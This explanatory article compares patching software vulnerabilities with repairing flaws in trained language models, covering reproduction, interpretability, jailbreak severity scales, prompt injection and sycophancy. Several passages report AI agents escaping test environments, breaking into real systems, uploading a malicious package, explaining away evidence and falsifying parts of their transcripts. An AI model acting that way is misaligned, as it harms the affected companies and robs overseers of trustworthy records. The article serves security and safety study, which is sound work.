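# Why flaws in trained models cannot be patched like software vulnerabilities

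## How software flaws are patched and how a trained model differs

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its developers did not intend, such as hand over other people's records. Maintainers usually fix it with a patch, a small change to the code that they send to everyone who runs the program. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding agents also have flaws, meaning behaviour their developers did not intend. Much of the vocabulary for reporting and repairing these flaws comes from software security, which is natural because an AI product is partly ordinary software. But the core of the product is a trained model, which consists of numbers that computers adjusted automatically during training. Much of what makes patching work depends on a person having written the code, and no person wrote these numbers.

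### One vulnerability from report to installation

Programs use a language called SQL to query databases. A website that looks up an account balance might build its query by joining a fixed piece of SQL to whatever name the visitor typed. If the visitor types SQL instead of a name, the database runs it as part of the command, and the visitor can read or alter data that should be out of reach. This attack is called SQL injection, and parameterised queries prevent it. GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) gives the example `SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?`, where the question mark stands for a name that the programmer passes separately. The structure of the command is fixed before the name is added, so the database treats whatever the visitor typed as a name, even if it is SQL.

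Django, a free framework for building websites, had a flaw of this kind in a niche function for map images in early 2026. An outsider who controlled the number that selects one band of an image could inject SQL. *Django · Django · CVE-2026-1207*, an entry in the security company Positive Technologies' database, traces the flaw to a failure to parameterise that number.

Django's security policy asks anyone who finds a vulnerability to write privately to the security team, describe where in the code it occurs and include a minimal working proof of concept so the team can reproduce it. The Django Software Foundation promises to acknowledge reports within three working days and aims to resolve them within 90 days. Once the team has confirmed a flaw and written a patch, it shows the patch to the reporter and asks whether it works. Maintainers of projects like this also run regression tests to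 find anything that worked before a change and fails after it. These automated tests feed the program known inputs and compare the results with the correct ones, and a good test suite catches most regressions within minutes.

The flaw also gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024) explains that each CVE number ties one vulnerability to one code base, so that vendors, researchers and customers know they are talking about the same fault. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-1207* (2026), the foundation reserved the number on 19 January and published the entry on 3 February. About a week before a release, Django publicly announces the date and severity and sends the full description and the patch to a short private list, mostly operating-system vendors. On release day it applies the patch,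 issues new versions and publishes an account of the flaw. For this flaw, it issued three releases and urged all users to upgrade.

A software patch can take weeks to reach users. Red Hat's *Bug 2436702* (2026), a ticket for the Linux distribution Fedora, was opened on 4 February and closed with a repaired package on 28 February. Older versions can still get the fix, because a small change to readable code is easy to apply to them. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-1207* (2026) lists repaired packages going back to Django 2.2, a series that Django itself no longer supports.

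### Six assumptions behind the routine

Software patching rests on six assumptions that developers seldom need to state: the flaw has a location, a local change removes it, tests show that nothing else broke, reviewers can read the change, maintainers can get it to every user, and the flaw stays gone.

Security fixes in software are usually small and local, though less reliably than the word "patch" suggests. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, examined more than 4,000 fixes from 682 open-source projects. The median security fix changed 7 lines of code, few enough for a colleague to read and understand, while the median for other bug fixes was 16. Of the security fixes, 70% touched a single file. Almeida and Andrade (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerability-Fixing Commits*, also found that fixes do not usually span many files or lines.

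Some security fixes fail, however. Li and Paxson estimated that about 7% left the hole partly open and about 5% introduced new errors. They extrapolated from 50 cases checked by hand and could trace only follow-up fixes that named the original, so the true rates are probably higher. In *A large-scale analysis of the effectiveness of publicly reported security patches*, Woo, Choi and Lee (2025) used an automated method on 8,100 patches and found that 5.9% needed a further patch. One was for Electron, a tool for building desktop applications. In 2018 its maintainers tried to block dangerous web addresses with a list of forbidden patterns, but the list mishandled upper- and lower-case letters, and the hole stayed open until they patched it again. Small fixes can also fail. Most incomplete fixes in the Linux kernel are small, according to *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete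 Security Bug Fixes* (2025).

Even for software, the least reliable assumption about patches is that they fix a flaw permanently. In February 2026 Django's security team wrote that almost every report it now receives is a variation on an earlier vulnerability. The map-image flaw resembled one from 2020. Two others in the same release involved column names that users can influence, a problem that had been reported repeatedly since 2022 and had already led to four security releases in a row in late 2025. Programmers must handle column names by hand because they cannot pass them as query parameters, which would be the cleaner fix. But because people wrote this code, they can redesign the part that keeps failing, and a contributor has already submitted a proposal to do so.

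### What a trained model consists of

A large language model is a fairly short program plus a very large file of numbers, called weights. Sidhpurwala and colleagues describe such models as mostly data with some code. The file holds billions of numbers, most commonly 16 bits each, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. To produce an answer, the program turns the text so far into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

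Training starts from random weights. The developer's computers run the model on a stretch of text, compare its prediction of the next piece with the piece that followed, and adjust the weights slightly so that the right piece would have been a little more likely. In the simplest form of training, each step replaces the weights *w* with *w* − η∇*L*(*w*), where *L* measures how wrong the prediction was, ∇*L*(*w*) points in the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η is a small step size. Each step changes a vast number of weights at once.

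In this first large run, pretraining, the model learns language, facts and most of its skills from an enormous collection of text. Post-training follows. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of software and models by security researchers at ETH Zurich, lists its usual ingredients: worked examples of following instructions, reasoning and staying safe, then pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model learns to refuse some requests during post-training. A refusal is a tendency that training produced in the same set of numbers that holds the model's other abilities, rather than a written rule such as "refuse to help with weapons".

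Most people use hosted models, which run on servers controlled by the developer or a business partner and are reached through a website or a programming interface. In a hosted system, other layers surround the model's weights. The operator, the company whose product it is, begins every conversation with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions such as "answer only questions about our airline". Safety classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models, check inputs and outputs and block some of them. The operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, and the developer can replace a classifier without changing the main model, so these layers are the natural place to respond quickly to a flaw.

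Jailbreaks and prompt injection are two recurring kinds of attack on models. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Zingg and colleagues give the example of a user who obtains instructions for building weapons. Prompt injection uses text in a document, email or web page that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a vendor might hide such text on a product page to make shopping agents buy a more expensive product. Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, but models have no equivalent of the parameterised query because they take in instructions and data as one stream of text.

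Some developers publish their model's weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model, with or without the surrounding layers. V4, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Meta's Llama 4 are open-weight models.

### The assumptions applied to a model

*Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, was an early statement of the problem. Lohn and Hoffman wrote that security staff expect a programmer to correct an oversight in software with a "relatively simple and localized change to the code". They pointed out that data shape a machine-learning model, so there is rarely a programming error of that kind to correct.

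Their main evidence came from image recognition, where faint noise added to a picture can make a model misread it. The winning entry in a competition to fix this weakness cut accuracy from 79% to 62% and needed additional training on over a billion images. The same kinds of alteration still fooled it more than half the time. Defending against one attack can also make another easier. For example, training a model so that attackers cannot hide a tank in an image may make it easier for them to make a tank appear where there is none. Cost alone could also rule out a fix. When OpenAI noticed a bug affecting its language model GPT-3, it could have corrected the training data and retrained the model, but it judged the bug not critical enough to justify spending an estimated $4.6 million.

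Lohn and Hoffman concluded that people who disclose flaws in models should emphasise patches less than mitigations, which make a flaw rarer or less harmful without removing its cause. That advice still holds, but their view that attacks on models were too unreliable to matter much outside the laboratory is out of date. Four years later, Zingg and colleagues note that attackers with no access to the weights already succeed at high rates in many cases. Lohn and Hoffman also expected responsibility to move from vendors to users. That fits models that users run themselves, but it fits hosted models badly because their users have no access to the weights.

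Zingg and colleagues concentrate on models whose developers publish the weights, training data and training code. These should be the easiest models for outsiders to inspect and repair, but they still compare poorly with open-source software. Readers cannot clearly trace a model's behaviour to its weights, and the training data are too vast to inspect in the depth needed. The main lightweight repairs are fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) and unlearning (training or editing meant to remove particular knowledge or an ability). Neither removes flaws reliably, and sometimes they only make the flaw harder to detect.

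Rebuilding a program is also more controlled than retraining a model. When a programmer changes seven lines and rebuilds, whatever the change does not touch comes out the same. Zingg and colleagues stress that training a model again with the same data and code, however, will almost certainly produce different weights. They raise this as a problem for verifying where a model came from, but it matters just as much for repair. A developer who removes some bad documents and trains again gets a model that differs throughout, and must test all of it again.

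The table compares software and trained models on the six assumptions. The software figures come from Li and Paxson and from Woo and colleagues, and most of the entries for models come from Zingg and colleagues.

| Assumption | Software vulnerability | Flaw in a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| It has a location | Usually one file | No clear link between particular weights and a behaviour |
| A local change removes it | Median fix of 7 lines | Fine-tuning and unlearning are unreliable |
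| Tests show nothing else broke | Mostly; about 5% of fixes cause new errors | Tests only sample an open-ended range of outputs |
| Reviewers can read the change | Yes | They see one set of numbers replace another |
| It can reach everyone | Yes, with delays | Yes if hosted; no for downloaded copies |
| The flaw stays gone | Mostly; 6–7% of fixes prove incomplete | No lightweight method gives that assurance |

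The assumption that a fix can be distributed is the only one that can hold better for a model than for software. A developer that hosts its own model can replace the copy on its servers, and every customer gets the new version at the next request. Zingg and colleagues say that no established mechanism exists for pushing patches to deployed models, which is true of open-weight copies because people run them offline and may have altered them so much that an update no longer fits.

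Software patches and model patches also differ in whom they protect. Software users install patches to protect themselves. With a jailbreak, the person running the vulnerable model may be the attacker, and the victim may be a stranger who has never used it. Zingg and colleagues give the example of someone who learns from a jailbroken model how to make a biological weapon. That person has good reason to keep the old version, and honest users don't protect the victim by updating theirs.

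They write that retraining from scratch is the only way to be certain that a vulnerability has gone. That can be true of a planted flaw, such as a hidden trigger learned from a few poisoned documents, because a model retrained without those documents would lack their effect. It is much less clear that retraining could offer certainty about a jailbreak, which needs no bad document to exist. They also write that a model generates new outputs by design and can produce unsafe ones even when its data and training code are sound. The retrained model might therefore share the weakness, and someone would have to look for it again.

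### Flaws that remain ordinary bugs

None of this applies to the code around a model. Sidhpurwala and colleagues exclude the platform a model runs on and the libraries that load and train it from their definition of an AI vulnerability, because the CVE process already covers them. In their view, an attack that only knocks a model offline is usually a software issue. Lohn and Hoffman also list bugs in machine-learning software that give an attacker access to the computers running it. Some models on public download sites have come with malicious code in the scripts that load them. Zingg and colleagues think open code helps with this danger, since reviewers can read a script and flag it.

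Anyone who receives a report of a flaw in an AI product has to determine early whether the flaw is in the code or in the model's weights. For example, a chat service that stores conversations in a database can be vulnerable to SQL injection, like any other website. Developers can fix this with parameterised queries, without retraining the model.

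## Reproducing a reported flaw, finding where it lies and grading it

A good proof of concept for a Django flaw triggers the flaw every time the security team runs it. A report about a chatbot is often a screenshot of one bad answer, and a developer who enters the same prompt will probably get a different answer. The model picks its words partly at random, so the bad answer might come up every second time or once in ten thousand. The screenshot also leaves out much of what affected the answer, such as the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the model version. A developer therefore cannot confirm a flaw from one screenshot or rule it out after one failed attempt to reproduce it.

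### How many tries a reproduction takes

Suppose a flaw appears in 1 of every 200 answers to a certain prompt. If the tries are independent, the chance of getting *n* clean answers in a row is 0.995ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the flaw at least once, 0.995ⁿ must be at most 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.995, or about 597.6, which means the developer needs 598 tries. Ten tries would expose the flaw about 5% of the time, and even 200 tries would miss it more than a third of the time. Dividing 3 by the suspected rate gives the approximate number of tries needed for a 95% chance.

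On average, 598 tries produce three bad answers, enough to show that the flaw exists but too few to tell a rate of 1 in 100 from a rate of 1 in 500. Yet at that rate, a service that handles a million such requests a day would give about 5,000 bad answers daily. Developers can make runs easier to compare by having the model always pick the likeliest next piece of text, but a flaw that depends on an unlikely pick may then never appear.

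The calculation also assumes that every try runs on the same system, but hosted systems change from week to week. In spring 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes the company made between 4 March and 16 April, each affecting a different share of users. At first, Anthropic did not reproduce the problems in staff use or internal tests. One bug stayed hidden partly because an unrelated change to the display suppressed it in most command-line sessions.

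Sometimes the model is no longer available by the time anyone investigates. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated with Redwood Research but could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the investigators had to rely on what the agents had written, mainly about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. Anyone who receives a report should therefore save the model version, the system prompt and the full conversation before changing anything.

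Repeating only the reported wording is too narrow a test for a jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, recommends that US agencies reproduce each reported jailbreak along with its variants and try it on models from across the industry. If several companies' models fail in the same way, one company's system prompt or server code is unlikely to be the cause.

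### Checking the layers in order

Once the developer can reproduce the flaw, they have to find which part of the product causes it. It makes sense to check the serving code first (the ordinary software that runs the model and passes text in and out), then the system prompt, the retrieved documents and tools, the safety classifiers, and finally the weights. Engineers can swap out each part around the weights and run the prompt again. They can't run the model without its weights, so they mostly identify the weights as the source by ruling out the other parts.

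A file of weights does not change by itself, so if answers get worse and nobody has replaced the file, something else is the cause. This happened in August and early September 2025, when users reported that Anthropic's Claude models had deteriorated. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the problem to infrastructure bugs alone. One bug sent some requests to the wrong group of servers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 at the worst hour. The routing was "sticky", so a user sent to a wrong server tended to stay there and get bad answers repeatedly, while other users noticed nothing. Another bug put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a compiler fault that disrupted the choice of the next piece of text.

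These bugs were hard to tell apart because they overlapped on a service that ran on several kinds of hardware. But they were in specific code and settings, which engineers could correct or roll back without retraining a model. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, records on 12 September that the company had found the root causes and deployed mitigations, and on 17 September that the incident was over.

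Engineers can check a system prompt by deleting it line by line and rerunning their tests. In April 2026 Anthropic did this with Claude Code and found a problem with an instruction it had added days earlier to keep replies short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regression, but on one test in a broader set, two models scored 3% lower with the instruction in place, and the company removed it.

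A tester can check retrieved content in a similar way, by replaying the conversation without the suspect document, such as a web page. If the bad behaviour stops, prompt injection is the likely explanation, although the model's tendency to follow injected instructions is still in its weights. Classifiers can also mislead testers. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes how its author asked Claude Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks, which triggered a classifier and switched the product to the older Opus 4.8. A user who missed the switch could easily report that Fable 5 had become less capable.

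Finding a fault outside a model's weights does not rule out a flaw in the weights themselves. Several Anthropic models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In July 2026, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, after a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and explained away strong evidence that their targets were real. Closing the connection would have prevented these incidents without correcting that behaviour.

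### Tracing a flaw into the weights and the training data

The most dependable way to study a flaw in the weights is still to change the input and see whether the behaviour changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this procedure in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026). Their system samples 30 responses to each prompt, flags unexpected behaviour, and then runs 5 to 15 experiments that each edit the prompt and measure how often the behaviour recurs. In one case it traced a coding mistake to misleading parameter names. Thirty samples are enough to find common behaviours, but a flaw that occurs in 1 in 200 responses would appear in them only about 14% of the time.

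Anthropic used the same approach on the worst of its incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Investigators edited the transcript and reran the model from various points. At one of these points, they added stronger signs that the target was real. The share of reruns in which the model's written reasoning acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took out-of-bounds actions stayed at about 45%. When the investigators added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, uploads by the original route fell to zero. Experiments like these show what triggers a flaw and what stops it, but not which weights are responsible.

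To find where a flaw lies, researchers look at activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text. Some patterns in the activations, called features, correspond to recognisable concepts. In June 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that training GPT-4o on bad material in a narrow area, such as insecure code, made it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They linked the change to a feature for a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the retrained model reduced them.

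Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, did a similar experiment on a smaller problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 of their two-choice questions correctly, but accuracy fell to 48.1% when they added a statement that the user intended harm. Suppressing a single feature associated with refusal raised it to 93%. This comes close to locating the behaviour, but the feature is a pattern in the activations that many weights produce together.

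A developer might also want to know which training documents caused a flaw. One training step on a document *d* changes the weights by −η∇*L*<sub>d</sub>(*w*). That step changes the model's error on the flawed answer *a* by approximately −η∇*L*<sub>a</sub>(*w*)·∇*L*<sub>d</sub>(*w*). If the two gradients point in similar directions, the error on *a* falls, so the step made the flawed answer more likely. Adding up these changes over every step that used *d* gives the document a score. Scoring every document in a large model's training would take an enormous amount of computing, and the scores would still be estimates. Training again without the suspect documents would test their effect directly, but it takes far too much computing to do for each report.

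Even a developer with full access to its own training data may be unable to find the cause of a flaw. Anthropic searched for the origin of Mythos 5's habit of reasoning its way past inconvenient evidence but found no definitive root cause. Automated graders flagged mild forms of the habit in 3.4% of reinforcement-learning episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training, so the training tasks did not seem to be encouraging it. Anthropic got a clearer result for a related behaviour by deliberately creating the suspected cause. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat on its tasks carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. This supports cheating during training as one possible cause of such attacks, but it does not show what happened in any particular production model.

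Methods for reading a model's internals are improving, but they cannot yet locate a flaw as precisely as a line number locates a software bug. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's team had shifted away from fully explaining how networks work, which has proved difficult, and toward safety research that can produce results within 6 to 18 months. One of its new priorities is finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team has had more success with tools that translate activations into ordinary text, though it does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. Google DeepMind's researchers described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

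*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such translation tool helped diagnose behaviours in Claude Opus 4.6 before release. But when Karvonen and colleagues asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour, none of the three activation-reading tools they tried improved its predictions. The tools usually picked up both the prompt feature and the resulting behaviour, but their output almost never identified one as the cause of the other. Most of the behaviours tested were simple, and the tools may do better on elaborate ones. For now, Karvonen and colleagues treat causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

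Researchers can also find causes that are not there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) notes that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Reading the weights directly can mislead in a similar way. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that strong connections can link parts of a network that are never active together on real text, and so suggest a function that does not exist.

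Some researchers are more hopeful. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most individual neurons, the basic computing units of a network, even in models with trillions of weights. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original versions, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. However, researchers had planted those behaviours and had the earlier version for comparison. A flaw that emerged gradually during pretraining has no clear earlier version to compare against.

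### Grading severity

Developers have to decide how urgent a flaw is long before they understand its cause. Software vulnerabilities are usually graded with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each one from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber objects that CVSS measures theoretical severity without accounting for whether attackers are using the flaw or can reach it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS for similar reasons.

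In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, after a reported jailbreak had led the US government to restrict access to Fable 5. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: none or informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores on four axes:

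- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. A zero here ends the assessment at CJS-0.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
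- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. Public techniques get the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

Assessors may raise the final grade above the total if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it below the total.

The grade for the same behaviour can still fall when someone assesses it again later. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it then, when no other tool could, would have represented a real capability gain. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak today would score zero on the capability gain axis and be graded CJS-0. Measuring capability gain therefore requires testing other models as well as the one in the report. In the Fable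 5 case, Resilient Cyber recounts, Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the same demonstrations. A later grade can also rise if a confidential technique leaks, because the leak makes it more discoverable.

The framework CNAS proposed a few days earlier covers much of the same material. It is meant for government use and applies to any kind of dangerous content, but it has no scoring formula.

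| What assessors judge | CJS | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of what the jailbreak makes available | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of requests it works on | Breadth | Universality |
| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponization | Partly under diffusion |
| How many people can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Whether it lasts beyond one exchange | No separate axis | Depth |

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that works for one answer may fail over a long conversation, or over hours of work by an agent that uses tools. Neither scheme has an axis for where the model runs, and Resilient Cyber argues that severity scores need one. The same jailbreak does far more damage on an agent with access to a company's live systems than on a customer-service chatbot. Resilient Cyber also doubts that outsiders will trust a scale maintained by the companies whose models it grades.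 It would prefer to see the scale merged with the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, a project of the security organisation OWASP that also covers flaws that don't involve a jailbreak, such as agents acting against their developers' intentions.

Anthropic lists several grounds for raising a CJS grade above the floor. One is that the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with others. Another is that no near-term mitigation is available, for instance because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch. To apply this second ground, assessors need some idea of how hard the repair will be before anyone has attempted it.

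## Judging whether the flaw can be separated from useful abilities

How hard a flaw is to repair depends largely on what else the model would lose with it. Django's fix for SQL injection took nothing useful away from its users, because no honest visitor needs to run database commands through a form field. Some flaws in models can be removed with as little loss. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of a model that opens too many answers with "Certainly". A developer can measure the habit and train it away with no significant effect on the model's other scores. But many flaws are useful abilities applied in the wrong situation, and removing them takes away something users want.

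### Prompt injection and hacking skill

An assistant that books a meeting requested in a customer's email is following instructions it found in text, and so is one that obeys a hidden line in a job application telling it to approve the candidate. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) by its technical director David C, explains why this flaw is hard to fix. A model only predicts the next token, or short piece of text, so it has no boundary between instructions and data like the one a parameterised query enforces.

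Developers have tried to detect injected text, mark parts of the input as data, and train models to prioritize their operator's instructions. David C accepts that these methods make attacks harder, but he sees them as imposing a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one. He compares a model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a model can do.

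Such limits make a model less useful. Under one proposal he mentions, whenever a model reads someone's text, its privileges would drop to those of the person who wrote it. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that the proposal's author acknowledged this would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

David C says there is a good chance prompt injection will never be fully fixed, but doesn't claim to have proved it. Training may well make models much better at working out whose instructions to follow. But users often want a model to follow instructions written by a stranger, such as the installation steps in a downloaded file. The model then has to judge whether the user would want each step carried out, and it will sometimes be wrong.

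Hacking skill is even harder to separate from useful work. Finding a vulnerability is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it, so even a request to "fix this code" can lead to a dispute about whether the model helped an attacker. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, makes the same point about chemistry: a model trained to reason like a doctoral chemist will understand explosives. Developers can separately train the model to refuse to share that knowledge with a terrorist. But a defender and an attacker can type exactly the same words, and a model that has only those words to go on cannot tell them apart, however its weights are changed.

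### Sycophancy and confident falsehoods

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by praising a weak business plan. In 2025 it led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o. It comes largely from post-training on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters prefer answers that agree with them, according to research summarised in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that they also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn to reproduce that preference.

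The same ratings teach a model to be polite, to accept corrections and to give users what they asked for, so a developer can't discard them. Still, sycophancy looks easier to separate than hacking skill, because the facts often show which response is right. Developers can write training examples in which the model accepts a user's correction of a wrong date, and others in which it keeps its answer because the user is mistaken. This works less well for questions of taste, such as whether a poem is any good, because they have no agreed answer.

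Models also state falsehoods with confidence. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Pretraining is part of the cause. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model has little chance of learning one that appears only once in its training data. Kalai and colleagues show that, for patternless facts like birthdays, the share a freshly pretrained model gets wrong should be at least the share that appear exactly once in that data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of all birthdays wrong. This holds even if every document is accurate, so removing inaccurate documents would not eliminate these errors.

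Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined used this kind of marking. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points by guessing, so it does better to say "I don't know".

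That model would have been right six times out of ten, and users lose those correct answers along with the wrong ones. At the extreme, a model that always says "I don't know" makes no false statements but is useless. But developers can choose where to set the threshold, and *The System Hallucination Scale* cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. Developers therefore have room to reduce confident falsehoods without removing any of the model's knowledge.

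### The older trade-off in image recognition

Researchers were already debating this problem in the 2010s, while studying how faint noise fools image-recognition models. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple case where accuracy and resistance to attack provably conflict. A model has to decide whether an input's label is +1 or −1. It has one strong clue, which matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak clues, each of which is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted very slightly towards the label.

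Suppose a model averages 10,000 weak clues, each shifted by 0.03 toward the correct label. A single clue is almost useless, but the noise in the average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the average is typically three standard deviations on the correct side of zero and gives the right label more than 99% of the time. If an attacker moves every clue 0.06 toward the wrong label, which is a small change compared with the clue's ordinary noise, the average is typically three standard deviations on the wrong side, and the model is right less than 1% of the time.

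A better model cannot avoid this conflict between accuracy and robustness. After the attack, an input whose strong clue is right looks just like an ordinary input of the opposite label whose strong clue is wrong. These misleading ordinary inputs make up 5% of the total, so a model with 99% ordinary accuracy can get at most a fifth of them wrong. Because the model can't tell the two kinds of input apart, it can be right about the attacked inputs only as often as it is wrong about the misleading ones. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. At 96% ordinary accuracy, the limit is 76%. A model that uses only the strong clue scores 95% with or without the attack, so in this example robustness lowers ordinary accuracy by about four points.

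Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found that real photographs also contain useful but fragile clues. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and altered each training picture slightly so that an existing model mistook it for another class. They then relabelled the picture with that wrong class. To a person, the pictures looked unchanged but mislabelled. Yet a new model trained on them classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly when the wrong classes were chosen at random. When each class was always relabelled as the same other class, so that learning from the visible features would give wrong answers, accuracy was still 43.7%. Normal training gave 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%. The faint patterns that attackers manipulate therefore carry real information about what is in a picture.

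Not every such weakness is tied to a useful ability. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a setting where a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust model exists, but ordinary training fails to find it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks on useful features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one set of weights. A developer could in principle remove a blind spot without reducing accuracy.

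### What the impossibility results prove

Several mathematical results suggest that no repair can be complete. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part, *P* = α*P*<sub>−</sub> + (1 − α)*P*<sub>+</sub>. Here α is the weight of the bad part before anyone enters a prompt. If α is above zero and the two parts are different enough, some prompt makes the whole model behave almost like the bad part. The length of that prompt in sentences is at most

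(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4),

where β measures how much each sentence helps to distinguish the two parts, and ε is how close to the bad part's behaviour the model must come.

Because the formula uses the logarithm of 1/α, making a behaviour much rarer adds little to the length of the prompt needed to call it up. In experiments on Meta's LLaMA models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With values of 20 and 10, the bad part has a weight of about one in 485 million, yet for an ε of 0.01 the formula gives a prompt of only 2.6 sentences. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer would add 0.7 of a sentence. Wolf and colleagues also conjecture that training on human ratings makes bad behaviour rarer but more distinct, which would make it easier to call up.

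The theorem assumes that the model is such a mixture and that its bad part behaves badly whatever the prompt. Wolf and colleagues could not extract the parts from a real model, so they fine-tuned models to stand in for them. The theorem covers only the model, not the safety classifiers around it.

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adapts Kurt Gödel's proof that no finite set of axioms can settle every question in arithmetic. He argues that, similarly, no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Adding a guardrail for each new failure doesn't solve this, just as adding axioms one by one doesn't make arithmetic complete. Blocking every prompt would be safe, but Vassilev requires a system to process acceptable prompts as well as block undesirable ones.

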